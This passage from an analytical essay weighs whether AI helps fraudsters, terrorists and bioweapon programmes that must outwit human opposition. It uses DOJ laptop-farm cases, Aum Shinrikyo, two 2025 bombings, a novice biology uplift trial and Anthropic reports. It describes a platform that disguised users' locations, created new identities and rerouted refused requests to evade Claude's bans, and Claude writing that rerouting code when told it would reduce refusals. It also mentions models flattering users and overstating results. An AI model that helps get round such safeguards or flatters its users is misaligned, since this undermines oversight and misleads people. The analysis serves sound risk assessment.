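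People have to supply those things. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a case in which conspirators used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. Helpers in the United States kept hundreds of the companies' computers in their homes so the workers could use them from abroad. Two of the helpers, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, also set up shell companies that received the wages and sent much of the money overseas.

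Other helpers specialised. A Ukrainian man sold stolen identities to the workers, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. Fortune (2025) reports that a woman named Chapman filled in identity forms and looked after laptops, and charged $176,850. In the Wang case, the American helpers received nearly $700,000, while the scheme raised more than $5 million for North Korea. The helpers' payment was high for storing laptops, and presumably some of it was compensation for the risk of prison.

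### Who gets caught

People who helped the North Korean workers did risk prison. Matthew Knoot ran a "laptop farm" in Nashville for about 13 months, until the FBI searched his home in August 2023. He then lied to investigators and destroyed evidence, but still went to prison. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* reports that his sentence was one of eight for such helpers in five months. In September 2026, the FBI went to more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. The Korea Times' *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026) reports two arrests and the seizure of 187 computers.

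The workers themselves are much harder to catch. Eight other defendants in the Wang case were still at large when the two Americans went to prison. North Korea leaves the riskiest tasks to people it can replace and keeps its own people where American police can't arrest them, and neither advantage comes from AI.

North Korea's remote workers have responded to better defences by involving more people. The AZB's *US Justice Department Targets North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* reports that, according to the FBI, the workers have reacted to stricter screening by recruiting more American helpers, and that some now subcontract whole jobs to other foreigners.

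These cases are better evidence about the human tasks than about AI's contribution. The National Law Review's *DOJ Makes Progress in Dismantling N. Korean IT Worker Fraud* (2026) reports that the scheme in an indictment unsealed in October 2026 began in 2019. The Wangs' scheme began around 2021, so North Korea could do this before capable chatbots existed. AI probably lets it use more workers with less training, but the court cases don't show how many more. The cases also overrepresent arrangements that the police could find. CrowdStrike, a security company that works with the FBI, identified about two new laptop farms a day in September, and one of its executives told Volz that these were probably a small fraction of the total.

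In both trades, AI can already do much of the work of handling mild opposition. It can keep a slightly suspicious person talking, give an employer plausible answers, and improvise within a conversation. People still handle most of the harder cases, such as a victim who is about to lose a fortune or an employer who wants proof of identity. They also do nearly all the work of surviving law enforcement. Much of that work depends on resources rather than cleverness, and better advice from a chatbot is a poor substitute for a friendly local official or a house in Nashville.

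### Large losses and single disasters

Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency passed through scam-linked accounts in four years. That is more than 75 times California's $1 billion threshold, but the losses come from many separate crimes, as with FortiBleed. A romance-baiting victim often loses tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $100,000 each, it would take 10,000 victims to reach the threshold.

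A scammer can fail with 99 strangers out of 100 and still get rich, because each failure wastes only a few messages and the next stranger hasn't heard about it. Someone who wants to kill thousands of people in one attack may get only one attempt, and can't drop a suspicious opponent for an easier target. Success at fraud shows that a group can find many weak targets, but it is much poorer evidence that the group could beat a strong one.

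AI also can't explain most of the money the scams have made. The insiders' accounts suggest it became the main tool for writing messages only in 2024, when the scams were already a huge business. Nobody has a good estimate of how much AI has added since.

Fraud could still contribute to a catastrophe indirectly. Volz reports that American intelligence officials consider the remote-worker scheme, along with cryptocurrency theft, a primary source of funding for North Korea's weapons programme. If AI increases that income, it may make the programme somewhat more dangerous. But North Korea already has the weapons and the scientists, and its government would decide whether to use them. The extra money is a reason to take the fraud seriously, but it is weak evidence that a criminal group with AI could cause a catastrophe on its own.

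## Terrorist secrecy: Aum Shinrikyo and lone attackers with chatbots

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, came to believe that it should hasten the end of the world, and in the early 1990s it tried to do so with biological and chemical weapons. It had money, followers and several years in which the police mostly left it alone, but much of its technical work was poor. It therefore looks like the sort of group that the reply to the sceptic is about, because AI might have supplied the technical skill it lacked.

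In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult and found that the secrecy that protected its weapons programmes also hindered the technical work. This is a difficulty for the reply, which treats operational security as something people can add to AI's technical help.

### Ten thousand members and about a dozen insiders

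Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, according to *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research. The Diplomat's *Cult Shadow Still Looms Over Japan* (2011) puts the cult's business assets at an estimated $1.4 billion and says that most of its funding came from a computer business. Aum was large and wealthy, so it does not support the claim in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* that its case shows chemical warfare is easy for a small group with limited means.

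Aum also had unusual freedom. In 1989, members killed a follower who wanted to leave, and later a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Japan gave religious organisations strong legal protection, and Danzig and colleagues call the police's pursuit of the cult "remarkably lax". According to a newspaper column quoted in Wittes's *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), the police had evidence of chemical weapons production but couldn't prosecute, because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell from a building where the cult was releasing what it hoped was anthrax. The police collected samples but didn't test them until after the subway attack two years later.

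None of this made the biological weapons work. The Council on Foreign Relations counts at least nine attempted attacks, all of which failed. The cult tried to produce botulinum toxin, a powerful bacterial poison, but the mice it tested the product on showed no ill effects. It released the product anyway near targets including two American naval bases and the Japanese parliament, and nobody seems to have noticed. One member reportedly fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but didn't get sick. The cult's anthrax was a strain used in vaccines. A member recalled that the pump meant to spread it "spouted like a whale", according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

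The chemical programme did better. Aum made sarin, a nerve agent, and its attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people. At the launch of his report, Danzig explained the difference by saying that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". This feel is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to convey in writing. The head of the biological programme had trained as a virologist and had little of this knowledge about bacteria.

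### The hurried attack of March 1995

In January 1995, the Japanese media began reporting on the cult's possible crimes and the investigations into them. The Japanese Ministry of Justice's *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* says that the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, feared a raid and ordered the subway attack to prevent it. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* dates his order to 18 March. Two days later, five senior members released sarin on trains passing through the district that houses the National Police Agency. By the ministry's count, 13 people died and more than 5,800 were injured.

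Aum may have been planning a larger attack than the one on the subway. The Los Angeles Times (2001) writes that the cult reportedly planned an airborne sarin attack for late 1995, using a Russian helicopter it had smuggled into Japan. If so, the cult improvised the subway attack because the police threatened to end its operation, and switching to a plan it could carry out in two days may well have saved lives.

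The attack failed completely as a way of handling opposition. The police still raided the cult on 22 March, and by early May they had more than 300 members in custody, some on charges as minor as riding a stolen bicycle or failing to return a library book. On 16 May they found Asahara hiding in a secret alcove beside a pile of gold bars.

The cult had reacted very differently to an earlier scare. In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three of its leaders for fraud in a land purchase, not knowing that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities on the land. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled both its chemical and its biological facilities. It didn't return to biological weapons in earnest until 1992, more than a year later.

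The most obvious difference between 1990 and 1995 is that the cult had no working weapon in 1990, but by 1995 it had sarin, which it could use instead of hiding. Danzig and colleagues conclude that even occasional police action can seriously disrupt weapons development, and the 1990 arrests support this conclusion. But police pressure is more dangerous once a group has a working weapon. If AI shortened the time a group needs to get one, it would also shorten the period in which even clumsy police action helps without risking an attack.

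### What AI advice could have changed

An AI adviser could not have fixed some of Aum's most important failures. Bleek thinks the anthrax attacks most likely failed because the cult never obtained a dangerous strain. Two key members told Danzig's team that those working on the project knew they had a vaccine strain and hoped to alter it. If that is true, they would have learned nothing new from a chatbot that pointed out the problem. They had chosen not to order from legitimate collections because they feared someone could trace the order, and better advice from an AI can't remove that risk.

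AI might have helped more with judgement. The cult sent members to an archive in Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines, and it bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium. An adviser with a basic knowledge of physics could have spared it both efforts. Leaders in the weapons programmes also exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara. An AI has no rank in a cult to protect, so it might have reported the result of the mouse test more honestly.

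But AI models can also flatter their users and overstate results, as Claude did with GTG-1002, and an adviser knows only what people tell it. A leader who wanted to impress Asahara could have avoided mentioning the mice. The most useful advice anyone could have given Asahara in March 1995 was that gassing commuters next to the national police headquarters wouldn't get the police to leave the cult alone. He didn't need AI to work that out, and it's far from clear that he would have listened.

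Bleek argues that the cult would have faced many other obstacles to a successful biological attack even if it had overcome the one that stopped it. This affects estimates of uplift. Suppose a plan has four steps, each with a 30% chance of success. The whole plan then succeeds about 0.8% of the time. An adviser who raises one step to 90% raises the total to only about 2.4%, while one who raises every step to 60% raises it to about 13%. On these invented numbers, AI would help a group like Aum more by giving moderate help with every step than by solving one problem very well. Steps that depend on materials or practice might not improve at all.

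Aum is only one unusual case, but it frightened many experts into predicting that others would soon follow. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes how several senior public figures and political scientists forecast a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years. The forecasts were wrong, which is some evidence that the obstacles are real, though it may also mean that few groups wanted to try. Danzig and colleagues draw a less comforting lesson from the cult's persistence. Its failures came before and alongside its successes, so a group that keeps failing may still succeed.

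### How secrecy damages technical work

The cult had 10,000 members, but roughly a dozen people in its inner circle carried out the attacks, and the leadership did most of the key technical work. Danzig and colleagues think keeping the work among the leaders made it easier to hide but cut the programme off from other people's skills. It also left decisions to people who were powerful rather than knowledgeable.

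Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues more generally in her 2012 article *Barriers to Bioweapons* that a weapons programme's success depends heavily on how people organise and manage the work. She argues that covert programmes suffer because secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge. In her book of the same title, she judges a programme by how well it creates scientific knowledge and passes it on. Managers keep people apart to avoid detection, but scientists solve problems by talking to each other and working side by side. A roundtable on the book, published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, lists some of the conditions that matter, including whether managers rely on trust or tyranny and whether specialists can understand each other's technical language. Aum's leaders killed people who tried to leave, so its scientists had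 reason to fear admitting that an experiment had failed.

A chatbot could weaken this trade-off. In 1993, a cult member with a question about bacteria could read a book, experiment, or ask a scientist, who might wonder why a cult wanted to know. Asking a chatbot avoids raising that suspicion. A chatbot could also help members who work apart, because it could answer chemistry questions for someone who isn't allowed to talk to the group's chemists.

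Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI solves the problem. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of her interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she thinks new tools don't remove the barrier because they require new expertise. This is persuasive for specialised laboratory equipment or design software, but less so for a general chatbot, since a user who doesn't understand an answer can ask for a simpler one. She was also speaking in January 2024, and models have improved greatly since then.

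Her argument about tacit knowledge is harder to answer. A chatbot can replace some of the conversations that secrecy prevents, but not the experience of working beside someone who has done the work before and notices mistakes a beginner wouldn't think to mention. Laboratory trials can test how far current models make up for that in biology. An AI adviser also reduces the need for outside contacts only when those contacts would have provided information. Aum needed bacteria as well, which it probably got through a sympathiser.

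### Las Vegas: a soldier's questions

On 1 January 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck packed with fireworks exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, was an Army special forces soldier who had deployed twice to Afghanistan. He shot himself just before the explosion. He left notes describing the attack as a stunt and a "wake up call" for the country, according to Fortune.

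Police found that he had used ChatGPT while planning it. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* lists his questions about how many explosives he would need, where to buy fireworks, and how to buy a phone without giving identifying information. He also asked whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Kevin McMahill, the sheriff who heads the Las Vegas police, called the use of AI a "game-changer". MPR News (2025) quotes him saying that this was the first U.S. case he knew of in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device.

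It is hard to see how ChatGPT made a large difference. A search engine could have helped with most of these questions, and the police haven't shown that Livelsberger would have failed without ChatGPT. He was also an experienced soldier, so he probably needed less help than most people would. The explosion caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel. McMahill thought Livelsberger had likely planned something worse, but the steel-sided truck absorbed much of the blast.

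Nobody seems to have recognised the plan and tried to stop it. Livelsberger needed to avoid attention for a short time, and his question about the phone shows that he was using AI for operational security as well as for facts. But at the hotel he had no opponent to outwit and no need to improvise. We can learn little from the case about how a person and an AI would cope with resistance, and it is weak evidence that AI made the attack more harmful.

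### Palm Springs: a chatbot and an accomplice

Four and a half months later, a car bomb gutted a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, died in the explosion. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025) report in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* that he had met Daniel Park in fringe online forums, where both argued that people should not have children. The authorities say that Park supplied chemicals and travelled to California to experiment with them in Bartkus's garage.

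According to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, Park paid for and shipped significant quantities of one chemical. Fox News reports that he spent about two weeks at Bartkus's home in January and February 2025, and that investigators later found laboratory equipment and large quantities of chemicals in the garage.

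The investigators also alleged that AI played a part. Fox News attributes the use of a chatbot to Park, while according to a CNBC headline listed by the AI Incident Database, the "suspects" used one to help plan the attack. Although at least one of the two had a chatbot available, Bartkus allegedly still relied on an accomplice to supply materials and work through experiments with him. This supports the distinction drawn from Aum's case, since a chatbot can answer questions but can't send materials or help with experiments in person.

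The charges against Park are only allegations, and they will probably never go to trial. He died in custody on 24 June 2025, about three weeks after his arrest, according to Cliffipedia's online encyclopedia article *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*.

### Chat records as evidence

An attacker who asks a chatbot for help instead of a friend avoids creating a witness but may leave a written record, often with a date and the exact words. In Las Vegas, the police went through Livelsberger's ChatGPT searches while they were still examining his laptop, phone and watch. ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025) reports that McMahill said the police had "clear evidence" that AI had helped with the planning. Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT how to get an anonymous phone, but the police could later read his ChatGPT records.

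In Palm Springs, investigators used a phone recovered from the scene to identify Park. They then included the alleged chatbot use in their account of the plot. Records matter even when the attacker dies, because they may lead investigators to someone who helped him or show what a surviving accomplice knew.

In both cases, though, the public evidence comes from what investigators learned after the explosion. Preventing an attack is harder because the questions may look harmless at the time. Many people want to know before a holiday whether fireworks are legal in Arizona, and someone escaping an abusive partner may want an untraceable phone. A provider that looks at a user's whole history is more likely to notice a plan, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, but a bomber may need only a few answers, spread over weeks.

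An attacker could avoid the provider's monitoring by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run themselves. That removes the chance of a warning before the attack, but the conversation may still be on the attacker's computer when the police seize it. That risk would do little to deter someone who expects to die, but it matters more to someone who hopes to escape or wants to protect friends.

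### Why fewer people can mean fewer leaks

Each person who knows about a plot might boast, lose their nerve, get arrested for something else or talk to an informer. A simple formula gives the chance that at least one of them exposes it:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

Here N is the number of people who know, t is the number of years the plot lasts, and p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year. If p is 2%, each person has a 98% chance of keeping the secret for a year. For 20 people to keep it for two years, that has to happen 40 times, so the chance that the secret survives is 0.98^40, or about 45%, and the chance of exposure is about 55%. Over the same two years, the chance of exposure is about 15% with four people and about 4% with one.

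If AI could do the work of 16 members of a 20-person plot, it would reduce the chance of exposure by almost three quarters. This may improve operational security more than any advice about phones, and it doesn't require the AI to be cunning.

But the formula multiplies the number of people by time. If the four who remain need ten years to do what 20 could do in two, the chance of exposure returns to 55%. AI gives a small group an advantage in secrecy only if it does the work of the missing people.

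The calculation also needs to include the AI provider, which might notice the plot and alert the police. If there is about a 28% chance of that each year, four people using its model over two years face the same total risk as 20 people without it. Nobody knows the real chance. It was evidently high for GTG-1002, but it is probably much lower for someone who asks a few ambiguous questions, and it would be close to zero for a group that runs an open-weight model itself.

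### Testing the formula against real plots

Research on Aum allows a rough check of the formula. If about a dozen people knew of the weapons programmes for the five years from 1990 to 1995, the formula with p at 2% gives a 70% chance of exposure. The police did receive signs of what the cult was doing, including the evidence they couldn't prosecute on and the samples they didn't test, but the cult still carried out its attack. The formula gives the chance that information gets out, but a plot fails only if someone also acts on it.

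The value of p also varied between members and over time. Bleek writes that members who had taken part in earlier crimes found it hard to leave because they were already implicated. The cult's violence therefore discouraged leaks from the people who knew most, although each murder also gave the police another crime to solve. Members of a small group without such a hold over them might be more likely to talk. But organisers usually recruit the people they trust most first, so the twentieth member may be a bigger risk than the fourth, in which case the formula understates the benefit of staying small.

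Palm Springs is a poor test for a different reason. Two people over about four months, from Park's visit to the bombing, make up less than one person-year, so the formula gives only slightly more than a 1% chance of exposure. But according to an earlier Fox News headline, Bartkus documented his plans in online posts before the attack. Someone who wants to send a message has a motive to reveal the plot, however few people are involved. Livelsberger also wanted the country to pay attention, though he left his explanation in notes to be found afterward.

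These cases show that 2% should not be taken as a measured value, but they don't provide a better estimate. They all ended in attacks, so they leave out plots that somebody exposed in time. To measure how much size matters, researchers would need to compare large and small plots, including foiled ones. They would also need to account for how closely the police were watching and for differences in ambition, since small plots may succeed more often just because they attempt something easier.

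### What a lone attacker gives up

A person working alone has no accomplice who might betray them, but also no one to fetch supplies, keep watch or point out that the plan is bad. Livelsberger, for example, might have benefited from a colleague who knew more about explosions. AI can do some of the checking a colleague would do, but the students in the hacking competition accepted nearly everything their AI suggested. A lone attacker who does the same has no second person to catch the AI's mistakes.

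Working with other people doesn't guarantee good checking. Aum had several people working on botulinum toxin and still released a product that hadn't harmed a mouse. A lone attacker with a blunt AI adviser might get more honest criticism than Asahara did. But a bomber has less chance to use that advice to fix mistakes than a hacker, who can usually paste the error from a failed command into a chatbot and try again. The bomber may learn about an error when the bomb goes off or fails to, with little opportunity to get more advice.

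The two attacks of 2025 were also far below the level of harm that counts as a catastrophe here. The Las Vegas attack caused seven minor injuries, and the only person who died in Palm Springs was the bomber. Aum injured thousands, but it had a large organisation and about a dozen insiders who knew what they were doing. AI would increase the danger most by letting a group of two or three attempt what took Aum years and millions of dollars. In Palm Springs, two people with a chatbot destroyed a building.

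## Biological weapons: a trial with novices and state-backed researchers

A biological weapon that spread from person to person could exceed California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries many times over in a single incident. Very few people know how to make one. Aum Shinrikyo had money and followers, and the police were lax, but its biological programme lacked practical skill. If AI could supply that skill, a group that already knew how to hide its work would face far fewer obstacles.

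### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps people with almost no laboratory experience. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory, attempting five tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the misuse filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody told the participants how to do the tasks or which materials to use.

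The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were to grow living cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

We can learn very little from a difference of one person. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

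The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could be anything from a moderate hindrance to a large help. For the whole central sequence, the upper limit was 2.35. Even at that limit, AI would raise the success rate only from 6.6% to about 15%.

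AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. In the AI group, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it, so a longer trial might have found a bigger difference. On the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI ordered materials sooner, but they were about as likely as the others to order the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to spot a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question, which was also a problem for the inexperienced hackers who relied on AI.

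The trial gives mixed evidence about whether tacit knowledge is a barrier. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone work conveys things that text can't. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. But more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

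The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped fund the trial and had an interest in a reassuring result. However, the researchers registered their main measure in advance and judged the samples without knowing who had used AI.

### What the novices didn't have to do

Nobody in the trial faced opposition. The participants had a legal laboratory already stocked with what they needed. They did separate tasks, some of them simplified, and never had to combine them into a complete project. They also worked alone, with no experienced person to consult, whereas a real group could recruit one.

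A group also needs only one of its members to succeed. If each of 20 novices had the 6.6% chance seen in the internet-only group, and their results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.934^20, or about 75%. But any of the 20 might talk to the police, and most would have contributed nothing. AI would help such a group more if it let the organisers succeed with two or three recruits, but the trial found no clear sign that it could.

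The results don't apply to experts, who can recognise a bad answer and correct it. They also may not apply to newer models, because those in the trial are more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

### Experts with a newer model

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 provides more recent evidence about experts. The two are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use. In one test of the model, Anthropic asked five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced AI user, to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper. This is close to the combination of people and AI imagined in the reply to the sceptic.

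Teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least help in obtaining and producing the biological agent. Every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic doesn't describe any comparison teams that worked without the model, so it is hard to tell how much of each plan the biologist and the operational expert could have produced on their own.

The division of labour was also less clear than the reply suggests. Experts who probed the model for dangerous abilities said it gave strong help with operational security and procurement. Those who tested it on chemistry said it covered points a scientist would miss. A scientist with no experience of concealment might therefore get a decent plan for it from the model.

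The model was worse at assessing whether a plan would work. It sometimes identified a flaw in a user's proposal but continued anyway. Its plans were optimistic, and reviewers repeatedly made it revise them. It recovered poorly when they pointed out its mistakes. A team relying on it would still need someone willing to say that the project was failing.

Another exercise tested whether AI could replace specialist knowledge. Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

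Anthropic says the result suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but if the six teams had finished in random order, generalist teams would have taken the top two places one time in five. Every team had the model, so we don't know how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. Nobody tested the teams' plans in a laboratory.

### Scientists who already had laboratories

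In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. All five involved getting around the controls that block Claude in certain regions, and at least four had a link to a state, such as government funding or a military research institute. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

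The scientists already knew how to work in a laboratory, but they used AI for much of their desk work. One had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistics and contingency plans. The application described access to facilities for handling dangerous viruses. Anthropic's filters allowed the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more harmful.

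A second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a virus that could become a pandemic threat. Claude helped plan the experiments, analyse data and edit the results. The filters limited the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judges that the help was mostly clerical. The researcher's group probably already had samples of the virus.

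Two more cases involved toxins, which don't spread from person to person. In one, a researcher used Claude to catalogue venoms and build software for designing new molecules, with painkillers among the stated goals. In the other, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The filters let most of this work through by design, because Anthropic built them mainly to keep novices away from known weapons.

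The remaining case shows how scientists can rely on someone else to get around an AI company's safeguards. Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make a virus more dangerous. The application made the research appear civilian, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Its developer disguised the scientists' locations and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

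Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The developer then changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developer presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude edited some of the results.

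The virologists didn't have to be good at evading bans, because the platform's developer did that as a service to customers. A scientist can apparently buy some of the adversarial skill, whereas people who reply to the sceptic usually assume that one operator supplies all of it. The virologists faced fairly mild opposition, though, since a banned customer can open another account, while someone the police catch with an illegal weapon can't start again the next day.

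### What the concealment proves

Hidden identities and vague progress reports do not by themselves show that research is part of a weapons programme. A scientist in a blocked region who wants Claude's help with a vaccine also has to hide their identity, and national research programmes may have ordinary reasons to keep details out of their reports. Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

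The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* treats these cases as perhaps the most worrying in Anthropic's report. Its headline goes somewhat further than Anthropic, which says the cases aren't evidence of an imminent biological threat. The company does say they show that researchers linked to states of concern routinely evade its controls to do work that could be used for good or harm.

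The scientists' own intentions may not settle the matter either. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Some learned the truth only when promoted to an inner circle. A programme organised like this can hide its purpose from an AI model, as GTG-1002 did, and from the scientist using the model.

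The cases are therefore good evidence that state-backed scientists want American AI models and can get them, but weak evidence about how much the models help in building a weapon. The scientists already had the expertise and facilities, and Anthropic doesn't show that Claude did more than speed up their work.

### Where the opposition comes in

A group that wants to make a biological weapon faces opposition from suppliers and AI providers well before any attack. Suppliers may refuse to sell it materials or may report it for ordering them. Companies that make DNA to order check what customers ask for, and Anthropic tests whether its models could help someone get past such checks. Mythos 5 succeeded only some of the time and didn't reach the lower of Anthropic's two warning levels.

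The group then has to stay hidden while it works. The novices in the trial spent eight weeks on practice tasks with everything provided, and most of them failed. A secret project would presumably take much longer. Unlike a hacker, who can work from a bedroom, the group would need equipment, deliveries and a building where neighbours may notice something odd. AI might let fewer people do the work, but they would still need the building.

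A state avoids much of this. Its scientists can order materials legally, work in guarded buildings and count on the local police to protect them. Foreign intelligence agencies may be watching, but states have experience dealing with them. Because states can train or hire scientists, they also need AI's help less than independent groups, which have to do much more of the hiding themselves.

An outbreak after an attack is also a contested setting, because the attackers face opponents who respond to what they find. These include doctors who notice unusual illnesses, laboratories that identify the cause, health officials who try to stop the spread, and investigators who look for the culprits.

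### Harm that continues without a strategist

For a disease that spreads between people, an attacker might not need any adversarial skill at this last stage, after the release, because the disease keeps spreading even if the attacker is dead or in prison. By contrast, a hacker who loses access to a network can do no more damage there, and an extortionist has to keep negotiating.

Contagious disease challenges the sceptic's first premise, that causing a catastrophe requires beating human opponents who adapt. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to two, then four, and the tenth round adds 1,024 new cases. Nobody has to deceive or outwit anyone. COVID-19 did enormous harm without anyone directing its spread.

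But health officials can change their plans after a release, and the attacker mostly can't. If R is the number of people whom each case would normally infect, and officials prevent a share c of those infections, then:

new infections per case = R × (1 − c)

If R is 2, preventing 60% of infections lowers it to 0.8, and the outbreak shrinks. Each case then leads to an average of five cases in total, including itself. If R is 6, the same effort leaves 2.4 new infections per case, and the outbreak keeps growing. Whether the attacker needs a strategist therefore depends on how contagious the disease is and how quickly people respond. A virus may evolve in ways that undo some of the officials' work, but the attacker can't rely on that happening when needed.

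The argument also assumes that the attacker has a disease that spreads well. According to Anthropic, the virus in one of its five cases kills roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, and hardly anyone is immune to it. But it doesn't yet spread efficiently between people. To change that, an attacker would need to do difficult research and find out whether it had worked. Anthropic couldn't check whether the designs its model produced in tests would work. If an attacker needs less adversarial skill after the release, more may depend on keeping a long research project secret beforehand.

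Many biological weapons don't spread from person to person. Aum's anthrax and botulinum toxin could have harmed only people the cult exposed to them, so for each new attack the cult would have needed more material and risked getting caught again.

A disease that spreads without a strategist directing it is also very hard to aim. It could easily reach the attacker's own country, which gives governments a strong reason not to release one. A government might wrongly believe it could protect its own people, and a cult that wanted the world to end might not care. But the groups most willing to use such a weapon have so far been much worse at making one than states have.

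Neither the sceptic's argument nor the reply to it covers accidents. Anthropic warns that research like that in its pandemic-virus case can lead to serious laboratory accidents. If a contagious virus escaped, it could cause a catastrophe without an operator, a plan or any adversarial skill. AI that sped up such research might therefore increase the danger even if every scientist meant well.

### Thresholds that assume a human partner

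AI companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards for models that cross them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and each describes the people who would be using the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a threshold for cyberattacks, called Critical, that a model can reach without much human help.

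| Threshold | The people using the model | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain, and use, a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Replace one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon |
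| Critical, for cyber (OpenAI) | Nobody who guides each step | Find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them |

For CB-2, Anthropic considers perhaps hundreds of specialists worldwide and harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. It compares what a team could do with the model to what the same team could have done with the best AI of 2023.

How much danger a model poses depends partly on who is using it. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, though it called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. Anthropic wrote in the same document that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true because CB-2 requires the model to replace a world-leading specialist, and a model can make a good team faster and more likely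 to succeed without meeting that requirement.

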